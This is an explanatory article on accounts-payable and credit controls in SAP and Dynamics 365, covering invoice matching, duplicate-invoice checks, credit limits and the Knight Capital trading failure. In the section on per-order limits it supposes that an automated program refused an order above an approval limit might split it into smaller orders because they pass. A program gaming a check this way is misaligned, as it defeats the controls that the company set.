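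SAP's *Supplier invoice blocked or in error due to missing goods receipt* describes companies with large numbers of stuck invoices because suppliers billed before the warehouse recorded the delivery. SAP recommends running a background job every two to four hours to release blocked invoices once their receipts exist. This saves the accounts department much unnecessary work, but it also means that whoever records the receipt can release the payment block without anyone in accounts looking at the invoice again.

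### Who sets the tolerances and who can change them

In Dynamics 365, the default unit price tolerance is zero for every item and supplier. A company can loosen it for one item, one supplier, a group of either, or a combination. The software checks nine combinations in a fixed order to find the tolerance and uses the company default last. A separate page sets the tolerance on invoice totals for individual suppliers.

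Three people at Fabrikam affect how the Malaysian order is matched. Ken, the controller at headquarters, makes two-way matching the company-wide policy and sets the tolerances. Cassie, the bookkeeper in Malaysia, raises the policy to three-way matching for computers from this supplier, because some deliveries there have gone wrong. Alicia, the clerk who writes the order, raises it to three-way matching for the mice, on that order only.

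Alicia's change makes the check stricter. A buyer who could also loosen it could switch the computers to two-way matching when writing the order. The accounts clerk would later see a blank in the quantity column, as with the USB drives, and no warning. A company that allows overrides on individual orders should therefore review those that use a weaker match than its policy for the goods.

Companies that use SAP set tolerance limits for each company code (a unit that keeps its own accounts), with separate limits for different kinds of variance. The people who configure SAP control these limits, but others can affect the result through a setting on the supplier's record or the order line, which determines whether SAP checks the invoice against specific receipts. SAP's *LIV*, another support note, describes cases where the software can automatically release invoices without this setting even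 though the billed and received quantities still differ, which an auditor who reads only the tolerance table would miss.

Some tolerance is reasonable, since few companies would want to pay a clerk to investigate a difference of 2 on a pair of mice. But the tolerance applies to every invoice, so small overcharges can add up. If a company buys 10 million of goods a year at an 8 percent tolerance, its suppliers could in principle overcharge it by up to 800,000 without the unit-price check flagging any invoice. Few suppliers know their customers' tolerances, so the real figure should be much smaller, but a buyer who knows them could tell a supplier exactly how much to add.

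### False receipts, inflated orders and services

The goods receipt may be the easiest record in the match to falsify. Suppose a company orders five machines at 8,000 each and the supplier bills for five without shipping any. The match fails until someone records a receipt for five. A dishonest warehouse worker could do this for a share of the 40,000. An honest one might do it because the supplier is complaining about late payment and the worker assumes the machines are somewhere in the yard. Either way, SAP's background job would release the invoice. A stock count would probably reveal the missing machines, but perhaps not until months later.

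An inflated order is harder to find than a false receipt. If the buyer orders five machines at 10,000 each when other suppliers charge 8,000, the company receives all five but pays 50,000 instead of 40,000. A stock count would not reveal the overpayment. The company has to check the price before it places the order, by comparing quotes or having someone other than the buyer approve the supplier.

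Services are harder to match than goods because nobody can count a consultant's hours on a loading dock. A company can still record a receipt for a service, but that receipt is only somebody's statement that the consultant did the work, and that person is often the manager who hired the consultant. Under two-way matching, the software checks the hourly rate but does not compare the hours with any receipt. A cap on the line total at least limits the bill to roughly what the company ordered.

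### Invoices with no order

The match also does not stop an invoice that has no purchase order, unless the company refuses to pay such invoices. The *Indictment* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York alleges that four defendants took part in a scheme to mail invoices for cleaning fluid to several thousand large companies that had never ordered any. It alleges that about 4,640 companies paid a total of about $3.7 million, or roughly $800 each.

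Prosecutors allege that the defendants chose large companies because accounts payable staff there do not order goods themselves. Those staff, they say, would be less likely to question whether another department had ordered the cleaner, especially during the pandemic, or to notice that the price was far too high. Small amounts would also attract less attention. Some companies asked for a tax form before paying, and the defendants allegedly sent one signed with an invented name. Weeks or months after payment, a box worth about $20 would arrive from a differently named company, often with a slip calling it a sample.

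A company that required an order and a receipt before paying would have had neither for these invoices. The indictment does not describe the victims' software or approval rules. The rules may have allowed small invoices through without an order, or someone may have approved the payment assuming a colleague had asked for the cleaner. The indictment also gives no exact count of the companies invoiced, so the share that refused to pay is unknown.

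### The fraud against Google and Facebook

A much larger fraud has a reputation as a failure of the same kind. Between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, obtained more than $120 million from two US technology companies. *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam* (Roberts, 2017) identified the companies and their supplier, the Taiwanese hardware maker Quanta Computer. OCCRP's *Extradited Lithuanian Man Pleads Not Guilty in US$ 100 million Fraud Case* (2017) put the losses at $23 million for Google and $99 million for Facebook. Responding to a widely shared post, the fact-checking organization Africa Check rejected the popular story that Rimasauskas simply billed the companies for things they had never bought.

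Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York give a different account in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the supplier and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of Google and Facebook then received emails that appeared to come from the supplier, with instructions to send money they owed for legitimate goods and services to the new accounts, and they did.

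If the companies owed the money, their orders, receipts and invoices could have been genuine and in agreement. The match would then have passed correctly, because it compares quantities and prices and does not check who owns the bank account. This is an inference, since prosecutors did not describe the matching checks at either company. Roberts, writing before the guilty plea, reported that Rimasauskas had forged invoices to trick the companies into paying. The prosecutors' later statement mentions forged invoices and contracts only as documents for the banks, to explain the large transfers. Google told Roberts that it had detected a fraud "against our vendor management team", which also suggests that the weak point was the supplier's details.

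A company can defend itself against this by requiring a separate check whenever a supplier's bank account changes. Before the first payment to a new account, someone could call the supplier on a number the company already had, since the number in the email may belong to the fraudster. Both companies told Roberts that they had recovered much or all of the money. The court sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

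### What the match requires of whoever enters the invoice

The person or program that enters an invoice should only be copying the supplier's figures. If the same account can also create the order or the receipt, the match still gives some protection, but how much depends on which of the two it can create.

An account that can enter invoices and receipts can make the company pay for goods that never arrived, but only for goods that a buyer has ordered, at about the price on the order. An account that can enter invoices and orders can inflate the price, but the company pays only after the warehouse records a delivery. An account that can enter all three has neither limit. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a Dynamics 365 practice exercise with the same title as the Fabrikam examples, has one manager create the order, post the receipt and record the invoice. That is convenient for learning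 the screens, but a company should not assign its real purchasing work that way.

Some other combinations of rights are just as risky. If whoever enters the invoice can also lower the matching level, widen a tolerance, approve a discrepancy or release a payment block, the order and the receipt no longer limit what the company pays. A different user should also hold the right to change a supplier's bank account, since an invoice can match the order and receipt and still be paid into the wrong account.

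The invoice figures entered in the system have to come from the supplier's invoice. Dynamics 365 can fill in the invoice quantity from the order, and SAP proposes values that the clerk overwrites when the invoice differs. These defaults save typing, but if the clerk accepts them without reading the invoice, the system compares the company's records with themselves, and the match passes regardless of what the supplier billed.

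## The duplicate-invoice check in SAP

A supplier waiting for payment may email a second copy of an invoice it has already mailed, and two clerks may each enter one. If the invoice belongs to a purchase order, the three-way match may catch the duplicate, because two invoices for 200 tires bill for 400 when the warehouse received 200. But an electricity bill usually has no order or receipt to match it against. SAP therefore has a separate check that compares each new invoice with those already in the system.

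### The six fields

The check is part of invoice verification, where clerks enter invoices against purchase orders. SAP's explanation of one of its messages, reproduced in Michael Management's *Check if invoice already entered as logistics inv. doc. number & &*, lists six fields on which the new invoice agrees with an earlier one:

- company code
- supplier
- currency
- gross amount
- reference number, normally the supplier's own invoice number
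- invoice date, meaning the date on the invoice and not the day the clerk enters it

SAP treats an earlier invoice as a match only if it agrees with the new one in every field the check uses. SAP's *Change Duplicate Invoice Check From AND to OR Condition For Supplier Invoices* describes a customer who wants a warning whenever the supplier and any one of the date, amount or reference agree. SAP has no such option. The looser rule would catch more duplicates, but it would also flag legitimate invoices from a cleaning company that bills $500 every month.

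A company can choose whether the check compares the company code, the invoice date and the reference number. A support engineer at SAP explains that it always compares the supplier and currency. Leaving a field out makes the check catch more, because fewer things have to match, so an administrator who selects all three fields to make the check stricter actually narrows it. Without the company code, the check can catch an invoice that two subsidiaries have both entered, although SAP's *Check for Duplication of Invoice Entry* warns that searching every subsidiary's documents can slow the system down. Without the reference number, it can catch an invoice whose number someone mistyped, but it will also flag two genuine invoices for the same amount on the same day.

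SAP's pages are inconsistent about whether the duplicate-invoice check compares amounts. According to the page on the customer's request, it always does. SAP's *Duplicate invoice error when re-uploading invoices after credit memo cancellation* describes the system rejecting invoices whose amounts differ from the originals, and explains that the amount is not a standard field. The support engineer quotes program code that compares the amount only when the reference number is left out.

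One possible explanation is that SAP searches both the accounting documents and the invoices in invoice verification that have no accounting document yet. The engineer's code comes from the search of accounting documents, while the list of six fields belongs to the message about invoices without an accounting document. A company can check its own system by entering a test invoice with the reference number and date of an earlier invoice but a different amount.

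### Invoices entered directly in financial accounting

Clerks can also enter an invoice directly in financial accounting, without invoice verification. The software then looks for an earlier invoice with the same company code, supplier, currency and date. It also compares the reference number, or the amount if the clerk didn't enter a reference number. SAP gives the example of two invoices dated January 1, 2024, both with the reference "TEST", one for 100 euros and the other for 200. The software warns the clerk about the second, which is sensible because a supplier rarely uses the same number twice and the different amount may be a typing error.

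If the clerk leaves the reference blank, financial accounting compares the amounts instead. Invoice verification does not compare its own documents in that case, at least in the older version that SAP's documentation describes.

In SAP's public cloud edition, the duplicate-invoice message in financial accounting is only a warning. SAP's *Change error F5117 control messages from Warning to an error* confirms that customers cannot make it an error, so a clerk can always post the second invoice.

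### One invoice, entered again four times

Suppose a tire supplier sends invoice 4471, dated March 2, 2026, for $10,000. A clerk enters it under supplier record 70015, and the company pays. A second copy then arrives, and another clerk enters it. The check is on and compares all six fields, and its messages are errors. The table shows four ways the second entry could go, and what would change if the company had left the reference number out of the check.

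| Second entry | What differs | All six fields compared | Reference left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nothing | Caught | Caught |
| Mistyped reference | 4417 instead of 4471 | Missed | Caught |
| Second record for the same supplier | 70388 instead of 70015 | Missed | Missed |
| Another currency | €10,000 instead of $10,000 | Missed | Missed |

When the check compares all six fields, it catches only exact copies. Changing the settings can let it catch a duplicate with a mistyped reference, but also causes more false alarms. No setting lets it catch a duplicate entered under a different supplier record or in a different currency.

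A company can easily end up with two records for one supplier. One department may set up "Smith Tire" and another "Smith Tire Inc.", each with a correct address and bank account. The software treats them as different suppliers, so the remedy is to find and block the duplicate before anyone uses it.

Flynn and Anderson (2006), in *County Payment Transactions*, found this problem when they audited the SAP system of Multnomah County, Oregon, which processed nearly 84,000 invoices in a year. Three years earlier, a consultant had told the county to review 580 suppliers that might have duplicate codes. Flynn and Anderson looked at 60 of them and found that staff had blocked 21 duplicate codes and left 38 open. They also found inconsistent reference numbers, mostly where suppliers put no number on their invoices and staff had to make one up. In some cases the same employee used different methods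 at different times.

These weaknesses led to few known losses. Flynn and Anderson tested 91 percent of the year's utility payments and found no duplicates, and the consultant had found few among the county's other payments. Most invoices probably arrive only once, and the county's central accounts staff also reviewed payments before issuing checks. The weaknesses matter more if a company drops that review because it trusts the software.

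### How a company switches the check on

A company switches the check on separately for each supplier by ticking a box called "Check Double Invoice" in the supplier's record. If the box isn't ticked, SAP doesn't check that supplier's invoices for duplicates. Anyone who can edit a supplier's record can untick the box. A list of all suppliers without the tick would therefore give an auditor better evidence than a test on one supplier.

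The company then sets each message to be an error (a hard block) or a warning. If it turns a message off, the software may find the duplicate and do nothing. The support engineer writes that customers often report duplicates the system should have prevented, and that the cause is frequently a missing setting. Staff who override system controls are another cause, according to the scope statement of *Citywide Duplicate Payments* (2020), an audit by the Kansas City auditor's office.

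According to SAP's *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check*, the check does not flag a new invoice as a copy of one created before the company changed the settings. If a company switches the check on in June, a second copy of an invoice created in May can still get through.

According to the same page, the check ignores cancelled invoices. A clerk who made a mistake can therefore cancel the invoice and enter it again under the same number, which is safe as long as the company hasn't already paid the cancelled one.

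Cancelling with a credit memo, a document that reduces what the company owes the supplier, works differently. SAP's page on re-uploading invoices describes clerks who cancelled a batch this way, then uploaded corrected versions that the system rejected as duplicates. The page explains that the check also covers cancelled documents, which contradicts SAP's other page. The results probably differ because a credit memo offsets the original invoice but leaves it valid.

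SAP recommends uploading corrected invoices with a changed reference number, for example with "-2" at the end. This is practical, but a dishonest clerk could make the same change to resubmit an invoice the company has already paid.

### Different messages for people and programs

SAP has four messages for duplicate invoices in invoice verification. The message that applies depends on how the new invoice arrives and where the earlier one is.

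| How the new invoice arrives | Earlier invoice has an accounting document | Earlier invoice exists only in invoice verification |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters it on screen | M8 108 | M8 462 |
| A program creates it automatically | M8 804 | M8 805 |

The company configures each message separately. The support engineer writes that M8 804 and M8 805 are off in the standard settings, and that some systems need a software correction from SAP before they have the automatic check. A company's system can therefore refuse duplicates that a clerk types in but accept those that arrive from another program. In that case, an auditor who tests the check only on screen will not find the problem.

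SAP's *Duplicate Supplier Invoice via Ariba not blocked* describes how an ERP system posted the same invoice twice, although there was only one order and one receipt. A clerk entered the invoice in the ERP system, and someone then created it again in Ariba, SAP's purchasing service, which sent it to the ERP system. The company had ticked the box for duplicate reference numbers but had not configured the four messages. SAP's remedy is to set all four to "error" and repeat the sequence as a test.

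When a user uploads a spreadsheet of invoices, SAP checks for duplicates under two rules. *"You have duplicate invoices in your worklist" in Import Supplier Invoices App* explains that one rule looks for duplicates within the uploaded list. This rule depends on the box in the supplier's record, and the company cannot reduce it to a warning. The other rule compares the list with invoices already in the accounts and follows the settings for M8 804 and M8 805. If those are only warnings, the software will reject two copies in the same spreadsheet but let a clerk post a copy of an invoice already in the accounts.

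It is harder to establish whether the check runs when a program sends invoices through an API, an interface that lets one program pass transactions to another without using the screens. SAP's *Duplicate Invoice Check* explains how customers can have the check for APIs and other automatic routes. But SAP's *BAPI/EDI/API* states that invoice verification does not check invoices that arrive this way, and SAP's *No Duplicate Invoice Check for API Posting* says that the lack of a check is expected behavior in the public cloud edition.

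Some of this disagreement may come from differences between products and routes. SAP files the page on API posting under its accounting interface, which lets programs post directly to the accounts. But on the page about the customer's request, which concerns invoice verification in the same cloud edition, SAP also says that it does not check invoices from automated interfaces. A company should assume that an automatic route has no duplicate check until someone has sent the same invoice through it twice and seen the system refuse the second.

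SAP leaves the check out because it is meant to stop people from accidentally entering an invoice twice. But a program can also enter an invoice twice, for example by resending it when the connection drops before the reply arrives. SAP advises companies to write their own check that searches existing invoices before the program sends a new one. This includes companies whose software agents enter invoices through an API, and their protection against duplicates then depends on the quality of the code they write.

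### Other gaps SAP documents

SAP reports that even when the settings look right, the invoice entry screen can miss an exact duplicate if the clerk pasted values such as the reference number from another document. SAP lists "unicode", the standard for encoding text, among the keywords for this problem. The pasted text may therefore contain an invisible character, which would stop two references that look identical on screen from matching.

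The check can also miss a duplicate if two clerks enter the same invoice under different document types, the codes SAP uses for kinds of accounting entry. SAP's *Invoice Duplicate Check for Different Document Types* describes the check missing a repeated invoice number under a different document type, even though the supplier, currency, amount and other fields matched.

The check can also miss a duplicate when clerks enter an invoice in two different places. SAP's *MIRO*, named after the invoice verification screen, describes a case in which a clerk enters an invoice directly in financial accounting and the same invoice then goes through invoice verification. No message appears, although the company has configured the check in both. The support engineer describes a related limitation. The check looks for earlier invoices in one table, and some kinds of entry never reach that table.

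The check mostly excludes credit memos. The standard software doesn't look for duplicates among them, so a clerk who enters the same credit twice may cause the company to underpay its supplier. SAP's *Duplicate invoice check does not validate credit memo against existing supplier invoice* states that the software doesn't compare credit memos with invoices either, even when the company code, reference and date are the same.

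In Business ByDesign, SAP's system for smaller companies, the duplicate-invoice check stops working if its date range is set too high. SAP's *Posting of Duplicate Supplier Invoices possible without Error Message* describes a company that had entered 100,000,000, probably to cover every invoice it had ever received, when the largest value that works is 100,000. The system accepted the setting and then posted duplicates without an error message.

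These support pages describe individual faults, and they give no idea how often each one occurs.

### How much public bodies pay twice

Public figures on duplicate payments include only those that got past an organization's controls and that someone later found. They cover organizations that use many kinds of software, so they cannot show how many duplicates SAP's check stops or misses.

Every two years, the UK's National Fraud Initiative compares records submitted by public bodies, including details of their payments to suppliers. It lists possible duplicates, which staff at each body investigate. For England, the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022* (2025) counts 819 duplicate payments worth £11 million between April 2022 and March 2024, or about £13,400 each. The bodies had recovered or were recovering £10.3 million of the total. They also corrected or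 deleted 548 duplicate supplier records. Luton Borough Council paid £34,000 twice after confusing suppliers with similar names, and got the money back only after threatening legal action.

Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) reports 260 duplicate payments worth £1.1 million, up from 146 worth £0.8 million in the previous exercise. Thirty-seven of the 260 came from the previous exercise, whose results some bodies were late in reviewing. Counting those in the earlier exercise gives a smaller rise, from 183 to 223. Audit Scotland also attributes the increase partly to better follow-up by many bodies, so it doesn't mean that public bodies became much more careless.

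The Public Sector Fraud Authority also cites an estimate that duplicates account for about 1.5 percent of an organization's outgoing cash, and suggests on that basis that they could cost English local authorities £1.9 billion and the NHS £1.31 billion. Those sums are hundreds of times the £11 million that the matching exercise found. The £11 million is surely too low, since it leaves out duplicates that nobody found and those that public bodies found themselves. But the £1.9 billion could be far too high, because it is 1.5 percent of all local authority spending on services, including wages, which do not produce supplier invoices.

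A US audit gives a figure between these extremes. The Jacksonville Council Auditor's Office's *City Accounts Payable Audit* (2025) examined 39,876 invoices, worth $560 million, that the Florida city paid over six months. It reports more than $3.8 million in duplicate payments, which the city itself had identified and corrected. If they all fell within those six months, they came to about 0.7 percent of the total. The auditors also found duplicate supplier accounts. Some city departments had written "cover letters" to serve as invoices so that the system could process payments more easily, which makes a check that relies on the supplier's invoice number less useful.

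A search after payment can use looser rules than a check at entry, because a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes and doesn't hold up a payment. It could, for example, list every pair of payments with the same amount and similar supplier names, which would include the tire invoice entered under a second supplier record. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Paying vendors twice is a problem* notes that specialized firms do this work for a share of what they recover. When a search finds a duplicate, the company still has to get the money back from the supplier.

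## Credit limits for customers and for trading programs

The credit check on sales orders is meant to limit losses from shipping goods on credit to customers who then go bankrupt. The company may never get back the goods or the money in such cases, whereas if it pays a supplier twice, it can ask for a refund.

### How the software adds up what a customer owes

The software sets the limit against the customer's credit exposure, which is what the customer owes plus what it will owe for goods ordered or delivered but not yet invoiced. SAP's *Different Types of Credit Checks* divides exposure into four parts. For a customer with a limit of 100,000, they might look like this:

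| Part of the exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Orders the company has not yet delivered | 20,000 |
| Deliveries it has not yet invoiced | 15,000 |
| Invoices that have not yet reached the accounts | 5,000 |
| Invoices in the accounts that the customer has not paid | 45,000 |
| Total | 85,000 |

When the warehouse ships an order, its value moves from the first row to the second and the total stays the same. The total falls when the customer pays or cancels. If this customer ordered another 20,000 of goods, the exposure would reach 105,000, so the system would hold the order.

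Whether the order passes depends on which amounts the company counts. Microsoft's *Credit limits for customers* describes three options in an older function, which is available only when the newer Credit management feature is off. The software can count the customer's balance alone (50,000 here), the balance and deliveries (65,000), or the balance, deliveries and open orders (85,000). Adding the new order gives 70,000, 85,000 or 105,000, and only the last is over the limit. Under the first option, the customer could place ten such orders in a week, and each would pass until the company began sending invoices.

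Companies that use SAP have a similar choice. SAP's *How to exclude open sales order values from credit exposure* describes a setting that determines whether open orders count. A company can also set a horizon date and ignore orders due for delivery after it. If the 20,000 of open orders above is due in four months and the horizon is two months, the exposure is 65,000 and the new order passes. That may be reasonable, since the customer could pay its older invoices before the later goods ship, but it works only if the company checks the customer's credit again before shipping them.

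Stock levels can also affect credit exposure. According to SAP's *Credit Exposure is not updated after creating Sales Order*, the public cloud edition values an order at the confirmed quantity times the price, so an order for an out-of-stock item has a confirmed quantity of zero and adds nothing to the exposure. A customer could place several large orders for a sold-out item, and their exposure would rise only once new stock arrived.

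### When the check runs and who can release an order

The company chooses when to check credit. SAP's *Credit and Risk Management (SD-BF-CM)* gives order entry, delivery and goods issue (when the goods leave the warehouse) as examples. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365, an administrator can select steps such as confirming the order, creating the packing slip and invoicing.

A check at order entry keeps a company from making or reserving goods for a customer who is already over the limit. But a customer who orders in March for delivery in June could stop paying in May, and only a later check will catch that. Checking at every step creates extra work, because an order that a credit manager has already released may go on hold again. Microsoft and SAP therefore both skip some checks after a release. Microsoft's administrators can set grace days. With two grace days, an order confirmed on day one is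 not checked again until day four. According to SAP, a released order in its public cloud edition can go through delivery and goods issue on the same day without a new check if its value has not changed. SAP's *No new credit check of released documents on the same day* describes the same behavior in its older systems.

The settings also determine what happens to an order over the limit. SAP can show an error that stops the clerk from saving the order, or a warning that still lets the clerk save it, according to Mastering SAP's *Make SAP Automatic Credit Management Work for You*. SAP can also save the order but block it, so the warehouse cannot deliver it. Microsoft's *Manually set, define, and check customer credit limit patterns* cautions that with the older function set to "Warning", the software still produces the packing slip, and the goods may ship unless staff know to stop them.

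In SAP, a credit representative can release, cancel or recheck each order on a list of blocked orders, or forward it to a colleague, according to SAP's *Work Lists for Credit Management*. Microsoft's newer feature collects held orders from all of a company's legal entities in one list. The person releasing an order gives a reason, and a company can require a second person's approval through a workflow. The software can also reassess the list and release orders whose problem has been resolved, for example because the customer has paid.

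Companies using SAP's public cloud edition cannot release an individual delivery that is blocked for credit. According to SAP's *Outbound Delivery Blocked for Picking or PGI*, when a customer is over its credit limit, the system blocks the delivery at picking and again at goods issue, even if the company has chosen "Warning". The app for credit decisions covers sales orders but not deliveries. SAP suggests raising the customer's limit, reducing its exposure by closing test documents, or unticking the block in the configuration. Raising the limit also lets through the customer's later orders, and unticking the block can affect other customers. A credit manager who only wants to release one delivery may therefore weaken the check for many others, and somebody has to remember to reverse the change.

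Microsoft's software has the opposite problem, because it offers several ways around the check. One switch exempts a customer from credit management, and another exempts a single order. A company can also write exclusion rules that override its blocking rules. In one of Microsoft's examples, the company blocks customers whose invoices are more than 61 days overdue but exempts one of them if its overdue invoices total less than $1,000. The exclusion works only if an administrator ticks "Release sales order", which makes the software skip every other blocking rule. That customer could have $900 overdue and order $5 million of goods without the software applying the credit limit rule. Some transactions never go on hold, including orders from call centers and points of sale.

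An upgrade can also remove the check. Microsoft's *Credit limit holds FAQ* explains that Credit management needs at least one blocking rule, but a bug in version 10.0.34 and earlier let the check work without one. When Microsoft fixed the bug in the next version, companies that had never written a rule lost their credit check. A limit of zero also means unlimited credit in the older feature but no credit in the newer one. An auditor who had benchmarked the credit check before the upgrade would need to test it again.

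### Limits on a running total and on each order

Suppose the customer with 85,000 of exposure splits its order for 20,000 into two orders of 10,000. The first brings the exposure to 95,000 and passes. The second would bring it to 105,000, so the system holds it. If the company instead required a manager to approve any order above 15,000, both orders would go through.

| Check | One order of 20,000 | Two orders of 10,000 |
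|---|---|---|
| Credit limit of 100,000 | Held | First passes, second held |
| Approval above 15,000 per order | Needs approval | Both pass |

A credit limit applies to a running total, while an approval limit applies to each transaction. If E is the current exposure, x the new order, L the credit limit and c the approval limit, the two checks are:

- running total: E + x ≤ L
- each transaction: x ≤ c

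Without a running total, n orders of size c can all pass and add up to n × c. Ten orders of 15,000 would total 150,000, and the approval rule would not prevent an eleventh. With a running total, splitting an order gains the customer at most the credit left under the limit.

A credit limit is poor at catching a single mistaken order from a good customer, though. If a customer with a limit of 1 million and an exposure of 50,000 orders goods worth 9,000, and a clerk types 900,000, the order passes because the total is only 950,000. The 15,000 approval rule would stop it. Companies therefore have reason to use both controls, and Microsoft and SAP offer both. Microsoft has one rule for the size of the order and another for the share of the credit limit used. SAP suggests a maximum order value for new customers who do not have a credit limit yet. Until somebody sets that limit, however, a new customer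 can place any number of smaller orders.

The distinction matters more when a program enters the orders. A salesperson who splits an order to avoid approval probably knows that this breaks a company rule, but a program whose order above 15,000 is refused might try two smaller ones only because they go through.

### What weakens a running total

A running total works only if it includes everything the customer has ordered. In Dynamics GP, an older Microsoft product for smaller companies, a customer can sometimes exceed its limit because the check leaves out open transactions already in the system, according to Microsoft's *Information about the credit limit feature that is used in Receivables Management*. People who look up a customer's credit on the Collections page in Dynamics 365 may also see old figures, because the amounts come from a snapshot that can leave out recent transactions until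 somebody creates a new snapshot. If the accounts department takes three days to enter a payment, the system may hold an order from a customer who has already paid.

Orders that arrive at the same moment cause a different problem. Suppose two programs each process an order for 10,000 from our customer. Both read an exposure of 85,000, calculate 95,000 and pass their order, so the exposure rises to 105,000 without any check failing. SAP describes this happening when companies process orders in parallel, including orders from other systems and from programs that create deliveries in batches. To prevent this, the software must read the total and add the new order in one step, so that the second order waits for the first. Two clerks will seldom save orders for one customer in the same instant, but a program that sends 50 orders at once could cause this overlap every time.

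A business with three accounts, each with a credit limit of 100,000, can owe 300,000 without exceeding any of them. Microsoft's *Customer credit groups* describes a shared limit for a group of accounts, including accounts in different legal entities. The customer's own limit still applies. In an example from Microsoft's *5 scenarios that show how credit limits are determined*, a customer with a limit of 10,000 in a group with a limit of 15,000 has an effective limit of 10,000. When someone adds a customer to a group, the software looks for the same account in the other legal entities and suggests adding it. It can't recognize the same business under a different account number, so staff have to find those accounts themselves.

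SAP can also divide one customer's credit into segments. SAP's example is a telecommunications company with separate segments for fixed lines, internet and mobile phones. Unless the company also watches the combined figure, a customer who is failing to pay for one service can keep buying the others.

A credit check that runs only at order entry misses later changes, such as a customer falling behind on payments before delivery. Some companies also check orders differently depending on how they arrive. Microsoft's older function has separate settings for orders that clerks type and orders that arrive electronically, so a company could check only the typed ones.

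The limit also needs protection. Microsoft lets a company turn off manual editing of limits, so staff can change a limit only by posting an adjustment, which leaves a record that someone other than the salesperson can review.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares, had a limit on a running total and a screen that showed the total rising, but neither could stop an order. On August 1, 2012, faulty software sent millions of orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

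Knight's router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares the child orders had bought or sold, and stopped sending more once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

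In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation. The new code would have worked correctly in a test on any of those seven servers.

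On August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started the old code, which no longer counted the shares it had traded. The router sent child orders continuously for 212 customer orders, producing over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 a second on average. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

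Knight had missed a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for early trading caused an internal system to send 97 emails to a group of staff, each mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Knight's controls failed for several reasons that also apply to credit checks:

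- Knight capped the price of each order at 9.5 percent from the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened, and it would have had nothing to say about how many child orders the router sent.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million. No software linked the limit to the sending of orders. At the day's average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second.
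- Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out orders the market had not yet filled, much as a credit check can leave out open sales orders.

When the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing on a screen that showed trades after they had happened. The screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held shares from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was installed correctly, but this made the problem worse because Power Peg began running on those as well.

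Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have shown the fault almost at once, since 212 went in and millions came out. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass that information to the router.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that send orders directly to the market, and requires them to have automated checks that act before an order gets there. Those checks have to be reasonably designed to stop:

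- orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders outside set limits on price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The rule requires limits on each transaction, on running totals, and on activity within a short time. A firm that sends 10,000 small orders in a minute could keep every order under the size limit and still breach the limit on short-term activity. The firm sets the figures itself, reviews its controls at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply.

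Human monitoring could not meet the requirement to prevent orders, because Knight's staff saw each trade only after it had happened. The SEC also warned that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme one. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales, grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. Even someone who understood the screen immediately and disconnected the router in five minutes would have let through about $740 million of trades. An automatic stop at $500 million would have acted after a little over three minutes. If Knight's loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $35 million by then.

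The SEC still saw a role for people. It found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and it faulted Knight for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A second technician would have had days before August 1 to check the eighth server, while the staff watching the screen had only minutes to act.

Knight had also reviewed its controls when the rule took effect in 2011 and decided that it complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself went wrong. In October 2011 another system used leftover test data to quote prices in live trading, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A test of one would not have helped, because it can show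 that an existing control works but not that a necessary control is missing.

Knight Capital agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under Rule 15c3-5. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were adequate, including those that halt a system when it starts behaving abnormally.

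### How trading differs from selling goods

A credit manager usually has time to respond, which Knight's staff did not. When SAP blocks a sales order, the order can wait in a list or the credit representative's mailbox until someone reads it, and the customer loses perhaps a day. The price of a share would change in that time, so a trading check has to reject orders outright. False alarms therefore do more harm in trading, which gives firms a reason to set their limits high.

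Errors in sales orders are also easier to undo than errors in trading. If a faulty program entered 500 orders for one customer overnight, the warehouse would still have to pick and load the goods, so the company could cancel any orders that had not shipped. Knight had traded with other investors, and it had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back those it owed at whatever price the market offered. Its own orders had moved those prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

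The legal requirements also differ. The Market Access Rule does not apply to a manufacturer, which may set its credit check to a warning or turn it off. Its auditor would then look more closely at whether customers will pay the amounts recorded as owed, but the company can choose to take the risk.

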